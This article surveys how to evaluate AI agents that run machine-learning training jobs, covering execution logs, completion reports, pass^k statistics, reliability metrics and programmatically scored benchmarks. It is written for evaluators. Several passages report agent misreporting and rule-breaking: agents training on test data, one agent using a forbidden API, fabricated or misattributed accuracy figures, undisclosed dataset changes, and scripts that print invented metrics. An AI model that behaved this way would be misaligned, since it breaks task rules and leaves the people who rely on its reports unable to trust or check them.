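# Evaluating AI agents as research and engineering assistants: the reliability of delegated tasks and the role of execution logs

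## What it means to delegate a training task to an agent, and what a log records

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling a tool such as a command line or a code editor, reading the result, and choosing the next call. Developers and researchers now delegate whole machine-learning tasks to such agents. The agent writes the training code, runs it, reads the numbers and reports back. The person who delegated the task often sees only a short message and perhaps a trained model. Evaluating an agent in this role means finding out whether the message is true and whether the agent would do as well on another attempt. Much of the evidence is in the log, which records what happened between the instructions and the message.

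By late 2026, the strongest agents can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to figures from the evaluation nonprofit METR reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Agents still do less well on everyday professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

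### The task and its vocabulary

An engineer might give an agent the instruction "fine-tune this model on this dataset, beat the baseline accuracy, report the mean over three seeds". Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. A training run is one execution of the training program, which feeds the model batches of examples and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. The program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and the engineer wants one of these checkpoints as the final product.

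The baseline is the accuracy to beat, say 82.0%, and might come from the current model or a simpler method. The seed is the number that starts the program's random-number generator. It determines the order of the training examples, among other things, so two training runs that differ only in their seed usually end with slightly different accuracies. The engineer asks for three seeds because a gain of two points over the baseline means little if changing the seed can move the result by two points.

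Engineers also split the data into three sets. The model learns from the training set, the engineer compares settings and checkpoints on the validation set, and the test set is saved for one final measurement. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) explain in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* that if researchers try many methods on the test set and report the best result, the reported accuracy is too high because they used the same data to choose the method.

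An agent is a language model, which alone only produces text, combined with a scaffold of prompts, tools and control code. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the scaffold gives the model the current context, executes any tool calls in its response, and appends the results before the model's next turn. The scaffold also handles permissions and compresses the context when a session grows too long. A score reflects both the model and the scaffold, and the choice of scaffold can matter a great deal. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% on PostTrainBench inside OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI, and 7.7% inside the open-source OpenCode, though Rank and colleagues did not repeat the OpenCode measurement.

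In a test, the harness is the infrastructure that hosts the attempt, records it and passes the result to a scorer, though Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "agent harness" for what most authors call the scaffold. A run is one attempt at the whole task, from instructions to final submission, and may contain many training runs. Because an agent can pass on one run and fail on the next, evaluators repeat tasks, and some report pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed.

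### From instruction to report

In a smooth run on the invented task, the agent might start by listing the files, opening the dataset and evaluating the starting model. It then writes a training script and tries it on a handful of examples. It launches one training run per seed, waits for the runs to finish, evaluates the three checkpoints and averages their accuracies. Finally, it writes a completion report, which is its own account of what it did and found.

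Real runs go less smoothly. Rank and colleagues gave each agent a base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100 graphics processor, but no starter code. In a condensed log they published, Claude Opus 4.5, running in Anthropic's scaffold Claude Code, trains the small open model Gemma-3-4B to complete Python functions, the skill that the benchmark HumanEval tests. The agent first measured the base model at 0% on 20 problems, then wrote a training script with a filter to drop examples that matched HumanEval problems. A time limit stopped its first training run, on 203,178 examples, at 38% complete after nearly six hours. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished training. The evaluation then crashed because a configuration file was missing, so the agent downloaded the file and measured 28.7% on 150 problems. After a last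 round of training on 30,000 examples, the model scored 37.3%. The whole run took 104 turns, nine hours and twenty minutes, and $4.62 in model fees.

A completion report on that run could be true and give only the final number. Readers would then have to check the log to learn that the first attempt failed, that the data was cut to a seventh, and how the filter worked.

### Four ways to arrive at "done, 84.1%"

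Suppose the agent on the invented task returns the message "done, 84.1%". In the best case, it did what the engineer asked. It chose its settings on the validation set, trained with three seeds, and reported the mean of the three test-set results, which were 83.6%, 84.5% and 84.2%.

But perhaps only one of the three training runs finished. The first seed gave 84.1%, the other two crashed when the processor ran out of memory, and the agent reported the single result as the mean. This is misattribution, because the report presents one run's result as the average of three. The engineer cannot tell how much the results vary between seeds, and the margin over the baseline may be luck. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) describes the same fault in a case where 20 of 24 intended training jobs succeed. A reviewer who reads only the 20 results may find them consistent.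 The fault can occur without deception, since a script that averages whatever result files it finds will leave out the failed runs.

Even if the three training runs finished and the average is correct, the training data may have included the test examples. In that case the model has seen the answers, and its accuracy no longer indicates how it will do on new data. Such leakage can happen easily. The function-calling benchmark BFCL, hosted on the sharing platform Hugging Face, has a subset named "train" that holds the evaluation data, and Rank and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on it for three of the four base models.

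The agent may also have fabricated the 84.1%, writing down a plausible figure after the evaluation script failed. A similar problem arises when the agent reports a real measurement of something other than the assigned task. Luo and colleagues tested two open-source systems that automate research from idea to paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on a symbol-classification task they had made up. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a valid method should score no higher than about 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies between 97% and 100% in four of its twenty runs. In those runs it had cut the dataset down or invented a new one, and the finished papers did not always disclose this. Luo and colleagues could tell the figures were impossible because they had set the ceiling themselves, but an engineer with an ordinary dataset has no such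 ceiling to check against, so 84.1% looks reasonable.

### Why the output may not settle it

The engineer could ask for the checkpoint and measure its score again. This is worth doing because it would probably expose an invented number. It would not expose leakage, because a model trained on the test set will score 84.1% on it every time. It also would not reveal that two seeds are missing if the agent hands over a single checkpoint, as it reasonably might.

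Waks and Glocker make the general argument that a reviewer can't always judge a package of results without seeing the plan agreed for the study. Suppose the package lacks a file that the claim requires under one plan but not under another. A reviewer who sees only the package must give the same verdict in both cases, so one verdict will be wrong. They also tested 18 language-model judges on eight pairs of study packages, each with one clean package and one containing a planted fault. When a fault left a visible contradiction, such as unequal computing budgets for the methods being compared, 16 to 18 judges flagged it, but only one flagged a missing metric file. The judges could abstain and often did, and none declared a faulty package clean. Because Waks and Glocker wrote all eight pairs themselves and withheld the agreed plan from the judges, the trial illustrates their argument more than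 it measures how often reviewers fail.

Luo and colleagues measured how much process records help. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, look for four kinds of flaw, with 200 projects for each kind, half of them flawed. Given only the paper, the model was right 51.4% of the time, close to chance. With the logs and code added, its accuracy rose to 74.0% overall and from 45.5% to 80.0% for data leakage. The leakage cases were artificial, since the researchers created them by editing the code and logs. A stronger model might do better with the same logs, but probably not much better with a paper that leaves out the relevant facts.

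It helps to distinguish the outcome, the process and the report. Anthropic illustrates the difference between outcome and report with a flight-booking agent. The agent's last message may say the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the training task, the outcome is the checkpoint and its accuracy as measured by someone other than the agent. Different processes can also produce the same outcome. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, mention agents that fix a software bug by copying the repair from the project's version history. An outcome score grades only the final submission, so it gives such an agent the same mark as one that worked out the fix.

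### What a full log contains

Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts: the task instructions and constraints, the tools and stop conditions that the scaffold supplies, any system prompt (standing instructions that precede the task), and the initial state of the files. Different parties supply these inputs, and reconstructing what the agent saw can take some work. Without the inputs, a reader cannot tell whether an agent cheated, because cheating depends on what the task allowed.

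During execution, the agent works in a loop, and the log records each turn's model output, often including written reasoning, followed by the tool calls with their arguments and the results, including error messages. The log should also record the context before each call, because scaffolds compress it. Rank and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted, about two and a half hours in, that the rules forbade generating training data with OpenAI's API. Around hour seven, after several failed training runs, it used the API to generate training data anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule had dropped out of the context by then. A copy of the context at hour seven would show whether the rule was still there. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) presents a framework, TRACE, that keeps such copies, along with tool definitions and file changes. It also stores both the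 model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported, since the same name may not always refer to the same underlying model.

Many agents delegate parts of their task to sub-agents, whose work forms separate branches of the log. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) examined one machine-learning research run in which the main agent made 554 tool calls and deployed sub-agents 79 times. The run generated about 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words), 89% of them by sub-agents, so a log of the main conversation alone would have missed most of what happened.

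The outputs are the final submission, the reason the loop stopped, and the grading. Kirgis and colleagues also want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision, because graders make mistakes. For example, a brittle matching rule can reject a correct answer.

### What a training job needs besides the conversation

A conversation log of the invented task might show the command `python train.py --seed 1` and, some time later, one line of output. That leaves open what `train.py` contained at that moment, which matters if the agent edited the file between seeds. A training job therefore needs several records of its own:

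- the code version, usually an identifier from a version-control system such as Git
- the configuration, with the seed, learning rate and other settings
- the data version, ideally with a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) for each split
- the job output, including errors and the exit code that shows whether the program finished or crashed
- the metric files that the evaluation wrote, one for each training run

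Together with the conversation, these records can separate the four histories of "done, 84.1%".

| What happened | Accuracy on re-measuring one checkpoint | Records that give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Correct run | about 84% | three completed jobs, three metric files, no overlap between training and test data |
| One seed reported as three | about 84% | two jobs with error exit codes, one metric file |
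| Test data in the training set | about 84% | data version and the code that loads the data |
| Number never computed | could be anything | no completed evaluation before the report |

Some research systems already keep more than this. The agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) commits its plans before running the experiments that use them, and leaves a single script that regenerates every reported number without calling a language model. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed 24 working research systems and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Trace, transcript and trajectory are common words for a log.

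### Log, report and reasoning

The log usually includes the model's written reasoning and, as the last thing the model wrote, the completion report. Both are text that the model produced, and neither proves what the computer did. If the agent writes "all three seeds finished" in the middle of a run, the exit codes can confirm or contradict that claim. Kirgis and colleagues value the reasoning because signs of intent often appear there before any action does, and the note about OpenAI's interface at hour two and a half shows that the agent had noticed the rule.

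Tool results are better evidence because the scaffold copies them from the machine, but the agent wrote the program that produced them. A one-line script can print "accuracy: 0.841" without evaluating a model, and the log will contain a genuine tool result. With one more line, the script can write the same number to a metric file. This is a good reason to store the code next to its output. Waks and Glocker accordingly treat the agent's transcript and narrative as untrusted, and assume that observations of what ran arrive by a path the agent cannot rewrite. They note that if this assumption fails, an intact record can still be false.

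## How reliability is measured over repeated runs

Even a complete and accurate log covers only one run. An engineer who plans to delegate a fine-tuning job every week also needs to know how often the agent will succeed, and measuring that takes repeated runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs, using three models and two scaffolds. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these small differences grew into different solution strategies. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and scores still varied when it was set to zero.

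### Mean success, pass@k and pass^k

The most common measure is the mean success rate, which many papers call pass@1. An evaluator runs each task several times, computes the share of runs that succeed, and averages over the tasks. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of the same task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed.

Pass@k suits someone who can test every result and keep a good one, such as a programmer with a thorough test suite. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn et al., 2024) proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where the agent must succeed every time. Pass^k also suits a training job that an agent runs every night without review better than pass@k does.

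To estimate pass^k, suppose an evaluator runs a task n times and c of the runs succeed. There are C(n,k) ways to pick k of the n runs, and C(c,k) of those picks contain only successes. The ratio is an unbiased estimate, meaning that it is right on average if the whole experiment is repeated many times:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c,k) / C(n,k)

With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 5, this gives 56/252, or 0.22. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 minus the average of C(n−c,k) / C(n,k). It equals 1 here because any five of the ten runs include at least three successes.

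Raising an observed success rate to the fifth power overestimates, on average, the chance that five runs all succeed. For an observed rate of 0.8, this gives 0.33. The bias arises because an observed rate that is too high by chance increases the result more than an equally large error in the other direction reduces it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that the equivalent calculation for pass@k gives values that are too low.

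A bigger mistake is to average over tasks before taking the power. Consider three invented tasks of different difficulty, with known success rates:

| Task | Success rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Hard | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.22 |

Raising the mean of 0.57 to the fifth power gives only 0.06. That calculation treats all three tasks as equally hard, but nearly all of the dependable success comes from the easy one. An engineer who has only the mean therefore can't calculate pass^k or judge how dependable an agent is.

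Real agents show the same pattern. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., 2026) ran seven models five times on each of 100 software tasks written by practising engineers. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 26.6% of its runs. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have earned full credit on all five runs for about 0.1% of tasks, but it did so for 9%. It earned full credit at least once on 47% of tasks. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on slightly fewer runs (23.4%) and succeeded at least once on fewer tasks (36%), but it succeeded on all five runs for more of them (15%). Which model is better depends on whether the user can check several attempts or needs every attempt to be right.

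These counts probably overstate Claude Opus 5.5's performance slightly. Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and reran any run that hit the step or output limit, which removed 27 of Claude Opus 5.5's runs and none of GPT-6 Astra's. Someone waiting for the work would count such a run as a failure. They also chose tasks that are difficult for current models, so the low absolute numbers don't carry over to routine work.

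Other coding benchmarks show similar gaps. Scores in *SWE Atlas* (2026) fall by a factor of two to three from pass@3 to pass^3. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 in all five. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 17 engineering simulation tasks, Claude Opus 5 had the best pass^3, at 78.8%. So an agent may be more reliable on a narrow set of tasks than on a broader one.

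### Why step errors do not simply compound

A popular argument holds that long tasks are bound to go wrong. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, it gets 70 steps right with probability 0.99⁷⁰, or about 0.49. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same model to reach a more hopeful conclusion. Solving the equation for length, an agent with step accuracy p completes a task of ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. At even odds that is 69 steps for an accuracy of 99% and 693 steps for 99.9%, so a gain that looks negligible on a single step makes tasks ten times as long feasible. (The time horizon, a measure used with some benchmarks, expresses task length in human working time.)

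Both conclusions assume that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs one. In practice, errors cluster. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a software agent's next step is wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. As an illustration, if whether a step is wrong depended only on the step before, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong. A 70-step run would then be free of errors about 12% of the time, compared with 3% if errors were independent at the same rate, because clustering concentrates the errors in fewer runs.

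Clustered mistakes don't prove that one mistake causes the next, since hard tasks produce more mistakes throughout. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) raises this problem and cites an experiment in which a model's accuracy fell after researchers planted wrong outputs in its history. Earlier mistakes therefore seem to cause at least some of the later ones.

Agents also repair errors. In the PostTrainBench run described earlier, the evaluation crashed because a configuration file was missing, and the agent downloaded the file and continued. Under the compounding formula, that run would have counted as a failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* replaces the formula with a model that has separate rates for making an error, recovering from it, and failing the run because of an unrepaired error. In this model, whether an agent gets through a long run depends mainly on how often it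 detects its errors and recovers. That is a problem for training jobs, where a serious mistake can go unnoticed. For example, a script that loads the test set into the training data runs without an error message and reports good accuracy.

This example also shows that errors differ in severity. A badly named output folder wastes a few seconds of the engineer's time, while leaked test data invalidates the result. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, with most failures benign and a few catastrophic. A single error rate per step hides this difference. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent compounding a useful null model, not a confirmed law. It also warns that the alternative may be no better, since runs tend either to go well or to derail completely, and researchers can't yet predict which will happen.

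### How many runs a claim needs

Measuring the reliability of whole runs is safer than calculating it from steps, but it takes more runs than most evaluators make. If an agent's true failure rate is f, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1−f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives approximately 3/n, the highest failure rate compatible with no failures in n runs at 95% confidence. To support a claim of 99% reliability, an evaluator therefore needs about 300 runs without a failure, or roughly 470 runs in total if one fails.

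Small samples support much weaker claims. The approximation is poor for very few runs, but the exact formula shows that, at 95% confidence, five runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, and ten with a rate as high as 26%. Directly testing a claim of 99% reliability takes about 300 runs. With ten-hour runs like those in PostTrainBench, that would occupy a graphics processor for 3,000 hours, so few people will ever do it for such tasks.

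The bound also applies only to the kind of task in the sample, so 300 runs without a failure on one dataset are weak evidence of reliability on another. Vrdoljak and colleagues found that the choice of tasks moved a model's score by 3.3 to 5.5 points either way, while repeating runs on the same tasks moved it by only 0.4 to 1.9. If the claim is about a whole class of work, an evaluator with a fixed budget usually does better to add tasks than repeats.

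Comparing two agents can take as many runs as certifying one. Bjarnason and colleagues found that a mean success rate based on one run per task shifted by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. Many published improvements are smaller than that. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) cites the same study's power analysis, in which detecting a gain of two points takes about 9 runs of the benchmark and detecting a gain of one point takes about 36. The number quadruples because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

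Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied a task much closer to the engineer's, in which agents had to improve the training code of a model that predicts flight delays. The researchers scored the resulting models on a hidden set of a million flights by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a delayed flight above an on-time one. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 spread across all six pairings' averages. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and the researchers estimate that a dependable ranking would take 39 to 113 runs of each pairing. Retraining from the same delivered code changed the score by only about 0.0002, so training noise accounts for little of the variation between runs.

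Running the task a few times still helped produce a better model. Choosing the best of three attempts by their scores on a separate evaluation set raised the typical hidden score by 0.0081, nearly as much as the spread between pairings. This only works if someone checks how the scores arose. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on the labelled evaluation file. These included the seven highest-scoring runs, so an engineer who kept the top result would have selected one that broke the rules. Pass@k, too, is only as useful as the check that identifies a success.

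### How much a report of "done" is worth

Without such a check, the engineer may have to rely on the agent's completion report. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent succeeds on 80% of runs and reports "done" after 95% of its successes and 60% of its failures. Out of 100 runs, 76 are successes reported as done and 12 are failures reported as done. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a run reported as done succeeded is 76/88, or about 86%, only six points above the 80% base rate.

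The agent's report of "done" is weak evidence of success because the agent so often writes it after failing. If it wrote "done" after only 10% of its failures, the probability that a task reported as done had succeeded would rise to 97%. That probability also depends on how often the agent succeeds. On harder tasks, where it succeeds 40% of the time, "done" is right only 51% of the time at the original reporting rates. Running the same agent again does not improve its reports, so an evaluator should measure how often it reports success after a failure separately from how often it succeeds.

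### A wider definition of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, built a set of measures that covers both repeated success and the agent's knowledge of its own failures. They released a draft in February 2026 and published an extended version at the machine-learning conference ICML. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, they divide reliability into four dimensions. Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions, and robustness means holding up when conditions change. Predictability concerns whether the agent's confidence indicates when it will fail. They use safety in a narrow sense, for how often the agent breaks operating rules and how much harm results. Twelve metrics, all between 0 and 1, make up the four dimensions:

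| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on the task |
| | Trajectory (distribution) | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often they use each type of action |
| | Trajectory (sequence) | 1 minus the average share of actions to edit to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| | Resource | exp(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation divided by mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
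| Robustness | Fault | accuracy with injected tool failures divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Environment | the same ratio with altered data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Prompt | the same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
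| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations, on tasks that have one |

Unlike pass^k, outcome consistency gives an agent that fails a task five times out of five the same score, 1, as an agent that always succeeds. The reasoning is that an engineer can plan around an agent that always fails at one known kind of task. Four successes in five runs score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The three invented tasks above, with success rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, would average 0.35. With only five runs, however, the scores can be somewhat too high. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but chance variation between runs raises its average score to 0.2.

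The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Within consistency, the two trajectory metrics together have the same weight as each of the other metrics. Predictability is measured by the Brier score alone. Safety is one minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, and Rabanser and colleagues exclude it from the overall score. An agent that caused maximum harm in 1% of its tasks would still get 0.99 for safety, and averaging that figure with the others would make the harm even harder to see.

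### What the reliability tests found

The ICML version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the study predates the models in ExpertCrowd-SWE. The agents worked on 165 questions from GAIA, which requires web research, file handling and some coding, and on customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers kept only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the rest.

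Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. For the robustness tests, GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task, with typos and abbreviations. The test software also made 20% of tool calls fail at first, with errors such as timeouts and server errors. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also read the logs for rule violations and judged their severity.

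Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, and the three companies' models scored similarly. The improvement was larger on τ-bench, where the agent chooses from a fixed set of tools, than on GAIA, where it searches the open web. *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the February draft, gives a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. The ICML version uses a different formula for this metric, so its scores can't be compared directly with that range. Outcome consistency is still the most difficult of the consistency metrics in that version.

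Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but took them in different orders. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones from the same family, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways. Most agents handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but several lost accuracy, especially on GAIA, when a user rephrased the request.

The results on predictability are most relevant to completion reports. Calibration improved in newer models, particularly Claude, so their average confidence came closer to their average success rate. Discrimination, which is how well confidence separates successes from failures, did not improve in the same way, and on GAIA it stagnated or got worse. An agent that fails about a fifth of the time can therefore be well calibrated on average without reporting lower confidence on the tasks it fails. On τ-bench, most models' confidence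 separated successes from failures no better than chance. Such ratings give an engineer almost no help in deciding which finished jobs to inspect.

Neither benchmark involves training a model. The time limits were ten minutes per task on GAIA and five on τ-bench, compared with ten hours on PostTrainBench. The study therefore can't show how consistent an agent is when it has to manage datasets, wait for training runs and recover from crashes over most of a day. The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark, and Rabanser and colleagues expect that other scaffolds, such as Claude Code, could produce different results. Its definitions of reliability are therefore easier to apply to training tasks than its scores.

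### Objections to the framework

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails needs no separate measure of reliability, but argue that current agents are far from that point and that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. Still, a separate measure adds less for highly accurate agents than this argument suggests, because the formula for outcome consistency sets a minimum score that rises with accuracy. An agent that is right 95% of the time can't score below 0.81. At 60% accuracy the minimum is only 0.04, so the metric adds much more information.

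The accuracy at which an agent's pattern of failures stops mattering depends on the stakes. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), Rabanser and four colleagues estimate that autonomous work in critical settings will need 99.9% to 99.999% reliability. By the rule of 3/n, demonstrating 99.9% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. In their post, the researchers concede that progress might be faster than they expect, since a straight line through their results reaches 100% within three years. They doubt the trend will stay linear because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

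Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming assistant should produce different ideas each time, and a research agent that tries several approaches may find a better one. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can drop or reweight a metric to suit their purpose. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, complains that they offer little guidance on choosing the weights, and suspects that correlated metrics may count the same property twice in the overall score. For a training job, it seems best to ignore the overall score and report outcome consistency and discrimination separately, since an engineer may not care about the order in which the agent read the files.

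The PREreview critic also questions two of the measures. Self-reported confidence can change with the wording of the question, and the harm scores depend on a language model whose own reliability is uncertain. Rabanser and colleagues answer that most users of commercial models have no practical alternative to self-reported confidence, because the companies don't expose the models' internal probabilities. They admit that the harm scores have this weakness and plan to validate them against human judgments.

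Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet fit general-purpose agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, what mix of tasks to expect, or which operating conditions to assume. They present their metrics as a working substitute until those questions are settled. A team that delegates one narrow kind of training job may be able to use the engineering definition now, by specifying its own datasets, computing budget and acceptance tests and then counting failures.

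## Benchmarks scored by a program

A benchmark provides the fixed task and fixed test of success that a team needs to count failures. In the benchmarks described here, a program computes the score from the files the agent produces, so nobody has to trust the agent's report that it completed the task. Evaluators can repeat these tests and compare agents on equal terms, but only on tasks where a program can check for success.

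### How a benchmark is built

The agent works inside a container, an isolated environment with the necessary software already installed, so that a missing library doesn't look like a mistake by the agent. It receives instructions, data, and limits on its time, hardware and sometimes model fees. When it finishes, a scoring script measures the result, usually on test data that the agent isn't allowed to train on. A human baseline, such as an expert's result on the same problem, provides a comparison for the score.

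*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) builds its tasks from published papers. The researchers used GPT-5 and a set of filters to narrow 1,387 papers from 2025 conferences to 90, then chose five by hand. From each paper's code they removed the new method and kept the datasets, the scoring script and the older methods the paper had compared it with. The agent must devise a method that beats the older ones, and the withheld method's published score serves as the human baseline. To check the setup, the researchers put the withheld methods back and reproduced the papers' scores with small deviations.

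One of the five tasks is to find a better way to explain which points in a time series led a model to its prediction. The agent starts with a description of the goal and the rules, the scores of older methods, and a results table with blanks for its own. It can search the web, but the search tool leaves out anything after October 2024 and blocks 160 addresses connected with the papers. It has one graphics processor, 12 hours and a $10 budget for model fees, and it can run the scoring script at any time. An agent built on GPT-5 took about four hours on average to reach its first attempt at this task and made about eight attempts per run.

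The script computes two versions of a metric for the quality of the explanation. Higher is better on both.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest older method | 0.448 | 0.573 |
| Withheld method | 0.463 | 0.602 |
| Agent's best run | 0.589 | 0.525 |

The agent beat the strongest older method by 31% on the first version and did 8% worse on the second. Garikaparthi and colleagues average the two, report an improvement of 11.5%, and count the run as surpassing the withheld method. Someone who cared mainly about the second version would call the same run a failure. A program did the scoring, but people decided what it should measure and how to combine the numbers.

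After each run, a separate agent checks the log, commit history and file changes for signs of tampering. The agent being tested is allowed to run the scoring script as it works, so it can also choose a method by its test score, a milder problem that the check wouldn't catch. With about eight attempts per run, this probably inflates scores only slightly, but the inflation would grow with a larger budget.

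### From Kaggle competitions to research papers

MLAgentBench (2024), one of the first benchmarks of this kind, measures how much an agent improves a model over the starter code. MLE-bench uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model, and checks whether the agent's submission would have won a medal. The medals provide a human baseline with little extra work. However, people have discussed old competitions online for years, so a language model may have been trained on the solutions.

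RE-Bench avoids this by using seven research-engineering tasks that its makers wrote, and it compares agents with human experts on the same tasks. CORE-Bench tests the more modest skill of getting a published paper's code to run and reporting the results correctly. The table gives the time and hardware for each benchmark, mostly from a comparison by Garikaparthi and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Source of tasks | What the program scores | Time limit | Graphics memory |
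|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAgentBench | mainly Kaggle | improvement over starter code | 5 hours | 48 GB or more |
| MLE-bench | Kaggle | result against human competitors | 24 hours | 24 GB |
| RE-Bench | written by hand | result against human experts | 8–32 hours | 640 GB |
| CORE-Bench | code of published papers | correct reproduction of results | 2 hours | 16 GB |
| PostTrainBench | seven existing benchmarks | accuracy of the trained model | 10 hours | 80 GB |
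| ResearchGym | 2025 conference papers | result against the withheld method | 12–24 hours | 12 GB |

A high score on one of these benchmarks may not carry over to another. ML-Master, which held the best score on MLE-bench, did so poorly on ResearchGym that Garikaparthi and colleagues moved its results to an appendix. RE-Bench has since become part of the task suite from which METR calculates time horizons.

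### One success in fifteen runs

Garikaparthi and colleagues ran their GPT-5 agent three times on each of the five tasks. Only one of the 15 runs, on time-series explanation, beat the strongest older method. Each task also has sub-tasks, such as testing the method on further datasets, and the agent completed 26.5% of them on average. Its scores averaged 39% of the withheld methods' scores, or 76% counting only the best of three runs. Pass@k and pass^k measure this same gap between occasional and dependable success.

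One success in fifteen runs is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 32%. This range does not account for the added uncertainty from covering only five tasks.

The researchers also tried to find out why the agent failed. When they gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, the results did not improve, and progress usually levelled off after about nine hours. In other runs they told the agent the central idea of the withheld method. On a reinforcement-learning task, where a program learns by trial and error, the idea was to train a generator to produce extra practice data. The agent restated this correctly in its plan, but the generator never produced any data, and the agent scored 71, compared with 4,101 for the published method.

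Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that carrying out an idea is a bigger obstacle than finding one. The evidence is mixed. On a task about tokenizing materials-science text, the best of three unaided runs scored 49% of the published result, and the hint raised this to 83%. That was still below the older methods, but the improvement suggests that finding the idea was part of the difficulty. Unaided agents also showed little range in their ideas. In more than 20 runs on one task, every method they proposed followed the same template under a different name.

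Given 24 hours and $20 each, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex completed more of the sub-tasks (43% and 63%), but their results were similarly uneven. Companies have since released several generations of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The figure of 1 in 15 therefore describes late-2025 agents and is a poor guide to how current ones would perform for an engineer.

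### Training a model in ten hours

PostTrainBench is closer to the engineer's fine-tuning job. Rank and colleagues give an agent one of four small base models and one of seven target benchmarks (28 combinations in all), then score the checkpoint it submits. If a language-model judge finds that the agent trained on test data or swapped in another model, the run gets the untrained model's score.

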